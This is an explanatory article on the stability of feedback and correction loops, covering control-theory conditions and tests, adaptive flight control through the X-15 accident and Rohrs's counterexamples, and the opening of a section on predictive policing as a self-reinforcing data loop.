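# Stability of Model Feedback and Correction Loops: Conditions and Tests

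## What a feedback loop is, when it is stable and how its response is tested

In a feedback loop, a model's output affects a later adjustment of the same model or of its next output. "Model" here can refer to the control law of an aircraft, a large language model or many things in between. Control theory, the branch of engineering that studies systems which act on measurements of their own behaviour, developed through work on amplifiers, thermostats and autopilots, and its questions now arise in machine learning too. For example, a bank may retrain its credit model on the loans that the previous version approved, or a company may train its chatbot on users' ratings of earlier answers. Over many rounds, such adjustments may settle, oscillate or keep growing. Which of these happens usually depends on a few quantities that an engineer can calculate or measure.

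### The parts of a loop

MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture *Feedback and Control* (2011) divides a control system into a plant (the system under control), a sensor that measures the plant's output, and a controller that bases its command on the difference between the desired value and the sensor's reading. For learning systems, a longer list is more useful: the model, its output, the sensor, the adjustment, and the delay between an output and the adjustment that responds to it. The sensor may be an error signal, a user rating, a program that checks answers, or a reward model (a second model that predicts which outputs people would prefer). The adjustment may change the model's weights, its training data, a controller setting, a penalty, or a draft answer.

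A model's outputs can feed back into it in several ways. They can become training data, as when a police department sends patrols where a model predicts crime, then retrains the model on what the patrols record. A sensor can score the output, and the score is used to update the model, as in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from numerical rewards. A critic, often the same model, can also comment on an answer, which the model then revises without any change to its weights.

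*Closing the Loop*, a 2023 workshop paper, draws finer distinctions among feedback loops in automated decisions about people, based on what the decision affects: who applies, the applicants' real characteristics, the features the model observes, the outcome, or the data for the next round of training. For example, a lender that charges a higher interest rate makes default more likely, which changes the outcome its model tries to predict.

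### A loop that corrects an error

Suppose that a loop has a target, and that in every round the sensor measures the error *e* (the target minus the output) and the adjustment removes a fraction *k* of it. This fraction is the correction gain. The error then follows

e(t+1) = (1 − k) · e(t)

so that after *n* rounds the original error has been multiplied by (1 − k) *n* times over. It shrinks to zero if 1 − k lies between −1 and 1, which means that *k* must lie between 0 and 2. Starting from an error of 100, a gain of 0.5 gives 50 and then 25. A gain of 1.5 overshoots the target every time but by less and less: −50, then 25. With a gain of 2.2 each correction overshoots by more than the error it was meant to remove, and the sequence runs −120, 144, −173.

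MIT OpenCourseWare's *Designing Control Systems* (2011) works through the same loop with a robot that drives towards a wall and has to stop at a set distance from it. The robot sets its speed ten times a second, in proportion to its distance from the stopping point. If it starts one metre too far away, the ideal gain, which corresponds to *k* = 1, makes it drive at 10 metres per second for a tenth of a second and arrive in a single step.

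### Delay and the stability margin

The ideal setting depends on a sensor that reports at once. If its reading is one round old, the adjustment responds to the previous error:

e(t+1) = e(t) − k · e(t−1)

To find the stable range, one looks for solutions in which the error is multiplied by the same number *z* each round. These satisfy z² − z + k = 0. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Control* notes for the same equation that the two roots sum to 1 and their product is *k*. Once *k* exceeds 1/4, the roots are a complex pair of size √k, so the error oscillates and its amplitude is multiplied by √k each round. The oscillation dies out only if *k* is below 1. One round of delay therefore halves the stable range, from 0–2 to 0–1, and a gain of 1.5, which was stable without the delay, now diverges.

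| Correction gain | Delay | Error, round by round | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | none | 100, 50, 25, 12.5 | settles smoothly |
| 1.5 | none | 100, −50, 25, −12.5 | overshoots, then settles |
| 2.2 | none | 100, −120, 144, −173 | diverges |
| 0.5 | one round | 100, 100, 50, 0, −25, −25, −12.5, 0 | overshoots, then settles |
| 1 | one round | 100, 100, 0, −100, −100, 0, 100, 100 | repeats every six rounds |
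| 1.5 | one round | 100, 100, −50, −200, −125, 175 | diverges |

Delay can make a loop unstable through overcorrection, because the error has already changed by the time the correction arrives. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Stability* gives the rule of thumb that a loop is unstable if the overcorrection is larger than the initial error. The upper limit on *k* falls to about 0.62 with two rounds of delay and about 0.45 with three. Delay also slows the response within the stable range, because the gain that gives the quickest response drops from 1 with no delay to 1/4 with one round.

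A stability margin measures how far a loop is from instability. The gain margin is the factor by which the gain could rise before the loop becomes unstable. At *k* = 0.5 it is 4 without delay (2 divided by 0.5) and 2 with one round of delay (1 divided by 0.5). Engineers usually compute it from the loop's response to oscillating inputs. *Design Criteria* defines it as the reciprocal of the loop's amplification at the frequency where the signal comes back half a cycle late, so that a correction pushes in the wrong direction. This definition gives the same values for the two loops here. *stability margins* describes the phase margin as the extra lag that a loop can take before it reaches the stability boundary. The loop with *k* = 0.5 stays stable with two rounds of delay and becomes unstable with three.

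### Loops that reinforce themselves

Many loops in machine learning have no target at all. A recommender system ranks an item highly, users click on it because it ranks highly, and the clicks raise its rank. A simple version is

x(t+1) = a · x(t) + b

where *x* might be the item's daily clicks, *b* the clicks from people who would have looked for it anyway, and *a* the loop gain: the number of extra clicks tomorrow for each click today. A fixed point is a value that the loop leaves unchanged, and here it is b/(1 − a). Any distance from it is multiplied by *a* every round, so the loop returns to the fixed point if *a* lies between −1 and 1. The correcting loop was a special case, with *a* equal to 1 − k and *b* equal to *k* times the target.

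When *b* is 10, clicks settle at 20 a day with a loop gain of 0.5, at 100 with a gain of 0.9, and at 1,000 with a gain of 0.99. All three loops are stable, but the last one multiplies the item's independent appeal by a hundred. At a gain of 1.1, clicks grow without limit, from 10 to 21 to 33 and so on. Loops with gains near 1 are also slow. At 0.99, it takes about 69 rounds to close half the distance to the fixed point, so after only ten rounds it is hard to tell the loop from one that never settles.

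Whether a loop is "positive" (amplifies a change) or "negative" (counteracts it) is a poor guide to whether it is dangerous, although people often assume that positive loops are the dangerous ones. In the examples, the self-reinforcing loop with a gain of 0.9 settles, while the correcting loop with a gain of 2.2 diverges. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) recommends asking instead whether a loop converges, and whether it converges to a desirable state.

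### Conditions for larger systems

A real model has thousands or billions of parameters, and its response is rarely linear. Three conditions extend the scalar results to such systems. In each, a map *F* takes the loop's state in one round to its state in the next.

The most demanding condition is contraction. *F* is a contraction if, for some constant *q* below 1, one round leaves any two states at most *q* times as far apart as they were before. If *F* also keeps the state within a closed set, the loop has exactly one fixed point in that set and approaches it from any starting point in the set. After *n* rounds, the distance to the fixed point is at most qⁿ times the initial distance. In the correcting loop without delay, *q* is |1 − k|. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) gives a modern version, in which repeated retraining on a population that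 reacts to the model converges to a single stable model if a quantity ρ is below 1. The difficulty is that the inequality must hold for every pair of states, including states the loop will never visit.

The eigenvalue condition is easier to meet but gives a weaker guarantee. Close to a fixed point, a smooth map is approximately linear, so a matrix can describe it. The eigenvalues of the matrix are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks disturbances in particular directions; complex eigenvalues mean that the disturbance also rotates. If every eigenvalue has a size below 1 (lies "inside the unit circle"), the loop returns to the fixed point after a small enough disturbance. If any has a size above 1, the fixed point is unstable, and if the largest has a size of exactly 1, the linear approximation cannot determine stability. For continuous-time systems, the equivalent condition is that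 all eigenvalues have negative real parts. The guarantee holds only near the fixed point. For example, the map x(t+1) = x(t)³ has a fixed point at zero with an eigenvalue of zero, which is about as stable as a fixed point can be. Starting from 0.5, it goes to 0.125 and on towards zero, but starting from 2, it goes to 8 and then 512.

The eigenvalue test applies to one fixed map, so it can mislead when a system learns, because learning changes the map. Ng and Kim, in *Stable adaptive control with online learning*, give an example that alternates between two linear maps on a pair of numbers. Both maps have eigenvalues of 0.9, so either one alone would bring the state back to zero. In alternation they take (1, 0) to (0.9, 10) and then to (100.81, 9), and every further pair of steps multiplies the state by about a hundred. Ng and Kim propose a monitor that checks the combined effect of the maps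 over a window of steps and accepts a new controller only if the combination shrinks every possible state. In their simulation, the monitor let the system switch only about once every 140 steps, and the state remained small. The method requires a known linear system, which few of the cases in later sections have, but it supports an old engineering rule of thumb that switching between stable controllers is safe if the switches are far enough apart.

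A Lyapunov function, after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, is a quantity that is zero at the fixed point, positive everywhere else, and lower after every round. It works like energy in a pendulum with friction: if it always falls, the system must come to rest. For the correcting loop without delay the squared error will do, because each round multiplies it by (1 − k)², which is below 1 exactly when *k* is between 0 and 2. With one round of delay the squared error fails. The table has a stable loop whose error goes from 0 to −25, so its square rises. A suitable function has to include both of the errors that the loop remembers:

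V = e(t)² − e(t) · e(t−1) + k · e(t−1)²

Each round multiplies *V* by *k*. At *k* = 0.5, *V* falls from 5,000 to 2,500, 1,250 and 625, even while the error overshoots the target. This *V* is positive away from zero only if *k* exceeds 1/4, so smaller gains need a different function. The result holds in any region where *V* falls, and it is global if *V* falls everywhere and grows without bound away from the fixed point. There is no general method for finding such a function in a nonlinear system, and finding one for a large neural network may be infeasible.

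All of these statements are about equations, which may leave something out. *End-to-End Stability of Online Active Learning in Large-Scale Neural Systems* (2026) gives an example from adaptive learning, in which a model updates itself from its prediction errors while in use. A classic guarantee for such learning requires strict positive realness, a property that restricts how parameter changes can affect the error, but large nonlinear systems often violate it. The section on adaptive flight control describes controllers that became unstable despite a proof of stability.

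### Stable on the wrong value

A loop can meet all the conditions above and still settle at the wrong value if its sensor is inaccurate. Suppose the target is 100, the output starts at 0, the gain *k* is 0.5 and the sensor reads 10 too high. The first reading is 10 and the apparent error is 90, so the output moves to 45. It then moves to 67.5 and 78.75, and eventually settles at 90, where the sensor reads 100 and the apparent error is zero. The stable range for *k* is the same as with an accurate sensor, and a higher gain, up to 1, only brings the output to 90 sooner.

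This is why "stable" in what follows never means "correct". The error signal from a faulty sensor is zero once the loop settles, so detecting the fault requires measuring the output in another way. A second sensor helps only to the extent that its errors differ from those of the first. *Automatic Stability and Recovery for Neural Network Training* (2026) adds a second measurement to neural network training. A controller checks each proposed update against a signal that the training objective does not directly optimise, such as the loss on separate validation data, and intervenes when the result departs from what stable training would produce.

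A sensor can also scale errors by a constant factor. If it measures every error as 50% larger than it is, a correction gain of 1.5 acts as a gain of 2.25, and a loop that would be stable with an accurate sensor diverges.

### Proportional, integral and derivative action

Most industrial controllers use PID, which combines three types of response to an error. According to IEEE's *Feedback control*, PID and its simplified forms run over 90 percent of the loops that control processes in factories and utilities.

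Proportional action makes the adjustment a fixed multiple, called the gain, of the present error. It responds quickly, but it falls short of the target when the process needs a constant input to stay there. In winter, for example, a purely proportional heater would switch off at zero error, so the room settles below the target temperature. If each unit of heat warms the room by one degree and the target is 20 degrees above the outside temperature, the room settles 10 degrees above the outside temperature with a gain of 1 and 16 degrees above it with a gain of 4.

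Integral action adds up past errors and keeps changing the adjustment as long as any error remains, so a loop that settles has a measured error of zero. The correcting loop above has this property because it adds each correction to the previous output. Too much integral action makes the response oscillate. Saturation, a limit on the size of the adjustment, causes another problem. The sum of errors keeps growing while the adjustment is stuck at its limit, and the output then overshoots while errors of the opposite sign bring the sum back down.

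Derivative action responds to how fast the error changes. It weakens the correction as the output nears the target, which reduces overshoot. It also amplifies noise, because noise changes quickly, so many controllers leave derivative action out.

The method applies to machine learning with little change. In *Using Control Theory for Stable and Efficient Recommender Systems*, Jambor, Wang and Lathia treated the accuracy of a film recommender as the output and the number of new training ratings as the adjustment. They approximated the relation between the two with the equation for a spring and damper, estimated its two constants from data, and used a PID controller to calculate how many new ratings the system needed to hold its accuracy at a set level. They aimed to maintain that level with few new ratings, not to reach the highest possible accuracy.

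### Tests of the response

In a step test, engineers suddenly change the target or the conditions, leave the change in place and record the output, which is called the step response. Its main features are overshoot, the distance by which the output passes the target, and settling time, the number of rounds until the output stays within a set distance of its final value. If that distance is 5 percent, the loop with *k* = 0.5 settles in five rounds without overshoot. At *k* = 1.5 it also takes five rounds but overshoots by 50 percent. Adding one round of delay at *k* = 0.5 lengthens the settling time to nine rounds and causes an overshoot of 25 percent. With the same delay, halving the gain to 0.25 shortens the settling time to seven rounds and removes the overshoot.

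Testing with a small perturbation limits the harm to a system in use. The tester moves the loop slightly away from its resting point and compares the deviation in successive rounds. If the deviation goes from 4 to −2 to 1, it is multiplied by −0.5 each round, and this factor estimates the eigenvalue. Like the eigenvalue condition, the test does not show whether the loop would return after a large perturbation.

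Simulating the whole loop allows larger shocks and far more rounds. The simulation has to include everything that responds to the model: the users, the sensor, the retraining schedule and the delay. Its results are only as accurate as its representation of those responses. Tests on the real system avoid this problem but can be too expensive to replace proofs. Ng and Kim calculate that it would take a million hours of test flights to show directly that 100 aircraft can fly safely for 10,000 hours each.

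In a stress test, the tester looks for the point of failure by raising the gain, the delay or the noise, or by removing good data, until the response deteriorates. In the delayed loop with *k* = 0.5, doubling the gain produces the endless six-round oscillation in the table, which confirms the margin of 2. Testing with noise can reveal a problem earlier, because a loop can amplify noise while it is still stable. If the sensor in the undelayed loop adds independent random errors to each reading, the variance of the output ends up at k/(2 − k) times the variance of the noise. At the stable gains of 0.5, 1.5 and 1.9, that is a third, three times and nineteen times the noise variance. One defence is a deadband, a range of small errors that the loop ignores; *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed* (2026) proposes deadbands for neural networks in control loops, modelled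 on detection thresholds in human senses.

The error in an unstable loop can stay within bounds. Suppose that saturation caps the size of each adjustment in the *k* = 2.2 loop at 150. From 100, the error goes to −50, 60, −72 and 78, then alternates between −72 and 78 indefinitely. Control engineers call this pattern a limit cycle. An observer who checks only that the output stays within bounds would pass this loop.

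### Why a frozen model reveals so little

The usual evaluation in machine learning freezes a model and scores it on a fixed dataset. In the worked example, this means measuring the error in a single round. Two loops with an error of 100 get the same score, though two rounds later one could have an error of 25 and the other 144. The loops differ in how the next round's data and adjustments respond to the model's outputs, which a fixed dataset holds constant.

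Jambor and colleagues note that the standard test of a recommender splits old ratings at random into training and test sets, whereas a deployed recommender receives new ratings all the time. On 20 months of film ratings, a system retrained every fourth month was considerably less accurate than one retrained monthly, a difference that no single split would show. *Closing the Loop* finds that bias corrections designed for a stationary system are often ineffective in the long run, because the system's decisions alter the later data.

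A developer has to observe several rounds to learn anything about the loop gain. In the loop x(t+1) = a · x(t) + b, three successive values are enough if there is no noise, because *a* is the second change divided by the first. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) derives a similar result for a least-squares model that retrains on data it has influenced. With a suitable penalty on large weights, the strength of the feedback can be calculated from two consecutive updates. A company that retrains once a quarter would need half a year to collect that minimum, and longer if its data are noisy.

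## Adaptive flight control: the X-15 accident, Rohrs's counterexamples and later flight tests

A control-surface deflection that barely moves an aircraft in the thin air at the edge of the atmosphere can turn it violently at high speed and low altitude. A controller with a fixed gain therefore tends to be too weak in one part of a flight or too strong in another. Engineers developed adaptive control in the 1950s largely to solve this problem. It adds an outer feedback loop to the ordinary inner one. The inner loop uses the error to correct the aircraft's motion, and the outer loop uses it to adjust the controller's parameters in flight, much as training adjusts the weights of a neural network.

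### The reference model and the MIT rule

Model-reference adaptive control defines the desired behaviour with a reference model, an equation for how an ideal aircraft would respond to the pilot's commands. During the flight, a computer solves this equation and subtracts the result from the aircraft's real output to get the tracking error *e*.

Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed the first well-known way to use this error in the late 1950s. Their "MIT rule" moves a parameter θ in the direction that reduces the squared error:

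dθ/dt = −γ · e · ∂e/∂θ

Here ∂e/∂θ is the sensitivity of the error to the parameter, and γ is the adaptation rate, which corresponds to the learning rate in machine learning. The rule is gradient descent on a system that keeps moving while the parameter changes, which is why a high γ is dangerous. Suppose that the plant behaves like a spring with a damper, y″ + y′ + y = θr, where *r* is the command and the correct θ is 1. For a constant command, the reference model's output settles at *r*, the rule becomes dθ/dt = −γ · r · e, and the error obeys

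e‴ + e″ + e′ + γr² · e = 0

Its solutions die out only if γr² is below 1. The plant takes time to respond to a new θ, so the rule keeps changing θ after θ has passed the right value, like the delayed corrections in the previous section. The loop gain grows with the square of the command. With γ at 0.5, the loop is stable at a command of 1, but at a command of 2 the oscillation grows.

### How the X-15's controller set its gain

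The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that NASA and the US Air Force flew between 1959 and 1968. The third of the three aircraft carried the MH-96, an adaptive controller made by Minneapolis-Honeywell. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes the MH-96's reference models as simple lags, with time constants of half a second in pitch and a third of a second in roll. The controller multiplied the difference between the desired and actual rotation rates by a variable gain. Rather than using the MIT rule, it kept this gain as high as possible so that the aircraft would follow the reference model closely in any conditions.

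The controller found the highest usable gain by raising the gain until the loop began to oscillate slightly, at the verge of instability. A circuit called the gain changer monitored the amplitude of this oscillation and adjusted the gain to hold the amplitude below a set level. The design deliberately kept the gain margin close to 1, and its safety depended on reliably detecting a small oscillation.

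The system flew 65 times. Pilots preferred it to the fixed-gain controllers of the other two X-15s for flight outside the atmosphere and for re-entry. But the gain was usually away from its critical value. Electrical noise and the pilot's commands could lower it at bad moments, and slack in the mechanical linkage could keep it too high. At high altitude the gain rose to its maximum. On the way down the control surfaces regained their effect, but the slack absorbed small movements, so no oscillation appeared until a larger disturbance took up the slack. By then the gain was well above the stable limit.

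Saturation caused a similar error in the gain changer. A large command pushed the electronic signal to its limit, where it could no longer carry the small oscillation that the circuit was designed to detect. The circuit detected nothing and raised the gain past its critical value. An oscillation then grew until the surfaces were moving at their maximum rate, and it continued as a limit cycle. Because the same tail surfaces controlled pitch and roll, saturation in one axis could leave no control over the other. NASA describes two flights on which the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll.

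In step tests on the X-15 simulator, the aircraft followed the reference model very well after a small roll command. But after a large one, the control surfaces reached their rate limit, the roll departed significantly from the model, and the aircraft slipped sideways.

### The loss of the third X-15

On 15 November 1967, the third X-15 broke up in flight and its pilot, Major Michael Adams, died. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls it the only aerospace flight accident in which crew died aboard a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

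Barshi, Statler and Orr report in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* that the motor of an experimental probe began arcing one minute after launch and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. Warning lights for the flight computer and instruments came on, and Adams reported them. The aircraft yawed slowly to the right while ground control told him that his heading was good. At 10:34:01 he reported a spin. The aircraft came out of the spin at 10:34:30 in an inverted dive. Seven seconds later, the MH-96 entered a limit cycle that drove the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate of 26 degrees per second. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds after that.

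The adaptive controller therefore did not start the accident, but it failed when recovery might still have been possible. NASA's accounts differ slightly on how this failure destroyed the aircraft. According to its 1971 report, the saturated controller could not damp the motions left over from the spin, which persisted until they exceeded the structure's limits. Barshi and colleagues instead attribute the destructive loads to the rapid oscillation of the control surfaces.

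The earlier causes are more a matter of judgement. The original accident board blamed distraction, a misread display and possibly vertigo. Barshi and colleagues find no evidence that disorientation affected Adams during the boost phase or the experimental manoeuvres. They put more weight on the untested probe, and on the failure of the aircraft's design and of ground control to warn him that his data and control were unreliable. But they do think he misread an attitude indicator with two display modes, and that he would probably have prevented the limit cycle by disengaging the MH-96 when he switched to manual control, as the procedure required. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, likewise treat the electrical, control and instrument failures as influences on the pilot's decisions, which makes it hard to assign the loss to any one part.

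*Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program*, by Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, simulates the aircraft and its controller, representing the electrical disturbance as an assumed 80 percent loss of effectiveness in one tail surface. The simulated aircraft drifted in heading, entered a spinning dive and developed a limit cycle, much as in 1967, but the simulation did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking manoeuvre or the recovery from the spin. A simulation can show that a failure would have been enough to cause the accident, but not that the failure happened. A modern adaptive controller completed the same simulated flight, partly because it calculated how much of the tracking error came from saturation and adapted only to the rest. The paper concludes that all of the nearly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with such a controller, but one simulated failure is far too little evidence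 for that.

### Stability proofs and their assumptions

The MH-96 had no general proof of stability. In the 1960s and 1970s, control theorists began to derive the update rule from a Lyapunov function, so that the proof came with the design. A first-order plant shows how this works:

dy/dt = −y + 2u

The reference model is dy_m/dt = −3y_m + 3r, and the controller applies u = −Ky + 1.5r, where *K* is an adjustable feedback gain. If *K* is 1 the plant matches the reference model exactly. For any other *K*, subtracting one equation from the other gives

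de/dt = −3e − 2(K − 1) · y

The designer does not know that 1 is the right value, but can choose the update rule dK/dt = γ · y · e. The function V = e² + (2/γ)(K − 1)² then changes at the rate −6e², because the terms that contain K cancel. V never rises, whatever the command and however large γ is, so the tracking error goes to zero. The MIT rule did not guarantee this. However, K need not reach 1. If the command is zero and the plant comes to rest, K stops at whatever value it has then.

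Proofs of this kind for larger systems appeared at the end of the 1970s. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) examined their shared assumptions in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*. All the proofs assumed that the designer knew an upper limit on the plant's order and its relative degree, which is the number of integrations between a command and its effect on the output. In digital versions, the delay had to be a known whole number of sampling periods. None allowed for persistent disturbances or for fast dynamics missing from the model. The usual versions also require constant plant parameters and a known sign for the plant's gain, and the adaptive parameters converge only if the commands are varied enough.

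The relative-degree assumption lets the designer make the error system positive real, meaning its output never lags or leads its input by more than 90 degrees. Real aircraft and machines exceed this limit at high frequencies, where actuators, sensors and bending structures add lag. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) note that even small neglected time constants can destroy the positive real property.

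### Rohrs's counterexamples

Rohrs and colleagues showed that such violations could make a provably stable controller unstable. The designer in their best-known example believes that the plant is the first-order one above, which engineers write as 2/(s + 1), with the reference model 3/(s + 3). The real plant also contains the fast dynamics

229 / (s² + 30s + 229)

The unmodeled dynamics are well damped and about fifteen times faster than the part of the plant the designer knows about. The trouble comes from the command r(t) = 0.3 + 1.85 sin(16.1t), a small constant plus a rapid sinusoid. *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues, 2013) analyses a version in which only the feedback gain adapts, starting from 0.65.

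The instability develops slowly. In the designer's model, the loop is stable for any positive *K*. With the fast dynamics included, it is stable only up to a *K* of about 17.03, where it oscillates at 16.1 radians per second, the frequency of the sinusoid in the command. The correct *K* is 1, so this limit still seems to leave a large margin.

At this frequency, however, the plant's output lags the command by 180 degrees, while the reference model's lags it by only 79. No value of *K* removes this mismatch, so the error persists. The update rule multiplies the output by the error, which gives y² − y · y_m. The first term is always positive, and the second is positive on average because the two outputs are more than 90 degrees apart. The sinusoid therefore keeps pushing *K* upwards.

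The constant part of the command works against this. Once *K* exceeds 1, the constant part of the output is too low, which pulls *K* back down. Both effects can be estimated by holding *K* fixed and averaging over a cycle. With γ at 1, the results per second are:

| Feedback gain *K* | Effect of the constant part | Effect of the sinusoid | Net change in *K* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +0.020 | +0.020 |
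| 2.1 | −0.022 | +0.023 | +0.001 |
| 5 | −0.018 | +0.034 | +0.016 |
| 10 | −0.011 | +0.090 | +0.079 |
| 15 | −0.008 | +0.963 | +0.955 |

The gain's rise slows almost to a stop near 2, then speeds up, because a higher gain brings the loop closer to its natural oscillation and so amplifies the sinusoid. Above a gain of 17.03, the loop is unstable even without the command. By this estimate, the rise takes about 23 minutes. In the simulation by Hussain and colleagues, the gain took 1,377.5 seconds, also about 23 minutes, to reach a boundary they set just below the limit.

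A test could easily miss such a slow failure. After ten minutes, the estimated gain is only about 2.3 and the loop is comfortably stable. With a sinusoid amplitude of 1.7 instead of 1.85, the upward push would be too weak and the gain would settle near 1.6. A slower sinusoid is also harmless, even if its amplitude is larger. For the command 0.3 + 2 sin(8t), the same calculation gives a gain of about 6, and the error in the simulation by Hussain and colleagues stayed below 1.

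A disturbance at any frequency, even a constant one, can cause the same drift. Suppose the command is zero and the sensor reads 0.5 too high. The reference model's output is zero, so the error equals the measured output, and the update rule raises *K* in proportion to the square of that error. A higher gain shrinks the measured error but never removes it, so *K* keeps rising. Starting from 1 with γ at 1, *K* would reach the stability limit after about eight hours. Rohrs and colleagues considered disturbances more worrying than commands, because an engineer can avoid certain commands but cannot shield a plant from every disturbance.

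Their general explanation is that the adaptation mechanism has infinite gain. It multiplies two signals, integrates the product and multiplies again. If both signals contain the same sinusoid, the output contains a sinusoid whose amplitude grows in proportion to time. They concluded that engineers could not use the existing algorithms with confidence. The argument over this result lasted for years. The journal version (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985) appeared with a commentary by the control theorist Karl Åström.

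The counterexamples violate the assumptions of the stability proof, so they do not contradict it. Including the fast dynamics adds a term to the error equation, and *V* can then rise.

### Repairs and what they cost

A dead zone switches adaptation off while the error is small. This stops the drift caused by a sensor offset if the designer knows in advance how large the resulting error can be. However, the controller never adapts in response to smaller errors. In Rohrs's example with the sinusoidal command, the error swings by about 0.41 even when *K* is exactly right, so a dead zone large enough to cover that error would be wider than the constant part of the command.

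Leakage, or σ-modification, adds a term −σK to the update rule, which pulls the gain towards zero, as weight decay does to the weights in neural network training. With γ at 1 and σ at 0.01, the averages above imply that the gain in Rohrs's example would settle at about 1.2, but if it started above about 11, the leakage would be too weak to stop it climbing. Leakage also biases the gain when nothing is wrong, which leaves a permanent tracking error. In quiet periods, the gain decays from the value reached through adaptation. If the plant needs feedback to be stable, the gain can decay until the plant starts to diverge, and the resulting burst of error makes the controller adapt again.

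Parameter projection keeps the gain inside a range that the designer sets beforehand. The range has to include the right value for every plausible plant and exclude values that would be unstable because of dynamics the model leaves out, so the designer needs to know something about those dynamics. Hussain and colleagues proved that, for a class of such dynamics that includes Rohrs's, projection keeps the output and the gain bounded for any bounded command and any starting state, as long as the gain starts within the range. When they simulated Rohrs's plant with the gain capped at 16.7, every signal stayed bounded, but the system became unstable when they removed the cap.

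The proof rules out a runaway, but the bounded behavior it allows can still be unacceptable in an aircraft. At a gain of 16.7, the gain margin is only about 1.02, and the output swings by about 8 while the reference model's output swings by 0.34. In another simulation, with a constant command of 10, the gain left the boundary region and returned to it in an endless cycle.

Persistent excitation means commands that vary enough for the data to determine every parameter. It makes the estimates converge, and a converging system can tolerate small disturbances. But the extra movement disturbs the flight and wears the actuators. The excitation also has to stay at frequencies where the model is accurate, unlike Rohrs's sinusoid.

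*Robust Sampled-Data Adaptive Control of the Rohrs Counterexamples* reports another approach, a digital adaptive controller that stabilises the plant and follows the sinusoidal command.

All these controllers also have to tolerate delay in sensors and computers. The delay margin is the longest extra delay a loop can take before it becomes unstable. Engineers calculate it once for a fixed controller, but in an adaptive controller it changes with the gain. In the first-order plant above, without the fast dynamics, it is 1.2 seconds when *K* is 1, 0.17 seconds when *K* is 5 and 0.05 seconds when *K* is 15. An upper limit on the gain is therefore also the first step towards a guaranteed delay margin, but it is not enough by itself because changes in the gain can also destabilise the loop, as in Ng and Kim's example. The boundedness proof by Hussain and colleagues follows a method that Matsutani,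 Annaswamy and Lavretsky developed for adaptive control with a time delay.

### Learning to fly an unstable aircraft

Engineers kept working on adaptive flight control. The design for NASA's Space Launch System, a heavy rocket, borrows concepts from the X-15's controller, according to NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*. The flight tests most relevant to stability come from Learn-to-Fly, a NASA project in which an aircraft builds its own aerodynamic model in flight, with little prior ground testing.

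*L1 Adaptive Control with Switched Reference Models* (Snyder, Zhao and Hovakimyan, 2021) reports tests of this method on a small uncrewed aeroplane. A learning program fitted a new aerodynamic model five times a second, and the main controller calculated its commands from the latest one. An L1 adaptive controller compensated for differences between this model and the real aircraft. L1 controllers estimate such differences quickly but filter the estimate before it affects the control surfaces, so that fast adaptation does not excite dynamics missing from the model.

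The learning program needed persistent excitation, so the system added small oscillations to each control surface in a different pattern. This excitation conflicted with the controller's purpose of keeping the flight steady. In simulation, a controller that rejected disturbances too well left the learning program with too little information to identify a model.

For the stress tests, the team made the aircraft less stable with a hidden feedback loop, which they started at the same time as the automatic controller and the learning program. The loop used surfaces that the learning program could not measure and the controller could not command. Engineers express stability in pitch as the static margin, which is the distance from the centre of gravity back to the point where the aircraft would be neutrally stable, as a percentage of the wing's chord. If the margin is negative, the nose swings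 further from its original position after a disturbance.

| Hidden feedback | Stability achieved | Automatic controller | Remote pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle of attack to the left elevator | Static margin of about −10% | Stabilised the aircraft and followed its route | Kept control with large stick movements |
| The same, but stronger | Static margin of about −16.4% | A couple of pitch oscillations, then recovery | Barely kept control at full or nearly full stick |
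| Roll rate to the inboard flaps | Neutral stability in roll | A few roll oscillations, then followed its route | Large oscillations at first, better on a second attempt |

The team had aimed to make the aircraft unstable enough in roll that a disturbance would double every half second. The available feedback gain made it only neutrally stable, so the test was milder than planned.

In the second flight, the controller began with a model of a stable aircraft and made large pitch errors for the first few seconds, while the learning program collected the data it needed. The program then identified the instability, the controller changed its gain, and the aircraft settled into fairly smooth, level flight. The adaptive controller's contribution also shrank, because the learned model now accounted for most of what the adaptive controller had been correcting. Snyder and colleagues say the recovery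 took a few seconds but give no figures for overshoot or settling time. Repeated runs gave similar results.

These flights show that the combined system can recover from a seriously wrong initial model, but not how much the adaptive controller contributed, because the team considered it too risky to fly the destabilised aircraft without that controller. The team flew the main controller with and without the adaptive part in normal conditions, but the learned models differed between the two flights, so the comparison is not fair.

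The stability proof did not fully cover the flights. The proof holds when the desired dynamics change with a new model, but only if enough time passes between changes. Snyder and colleagues could verify stability for the range of dynamics they considered if changes were at least 2.15 seconds apart. The aircraft updated its model every 0.2 seconds, and they could not find a proof for that rate. They suggest that the condition is stricter than necessary, since the learned model settled within seconds and the switching then stopped. That is plausible, but the evidence for stability during those first seconds comes from the flights themselves, which used one small aircraft with a safety pilot ready to take over.

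## Predictive policing: patrols that generate their own data

Predictive policing software uses records of past crimes to estimate where crime is most likely next, and recommends patrols there. The officers record the crimes they find, and the software adds these records to its data before making its next estimate. A flight controller's sensors measure the aircraft's motion whatever the control surfaces are doing. In predictive policing the patrols are the sensors, so a department that relies on crimes its officers discover measures crime only where the software's previous estimate sent them.

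The best-known product, PredPol, borrows its method from the study of earthquake aftershocks. It divides a city into boxes 500 feet square and calculates a crime rate for each. Every recorded crime immediately raises the rate of its box, and the increase then fades exponentially. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) repeats a critic's argument that the method works better for earthquakes because seismographs are everywhere and so register an earthquake wherever it happens.

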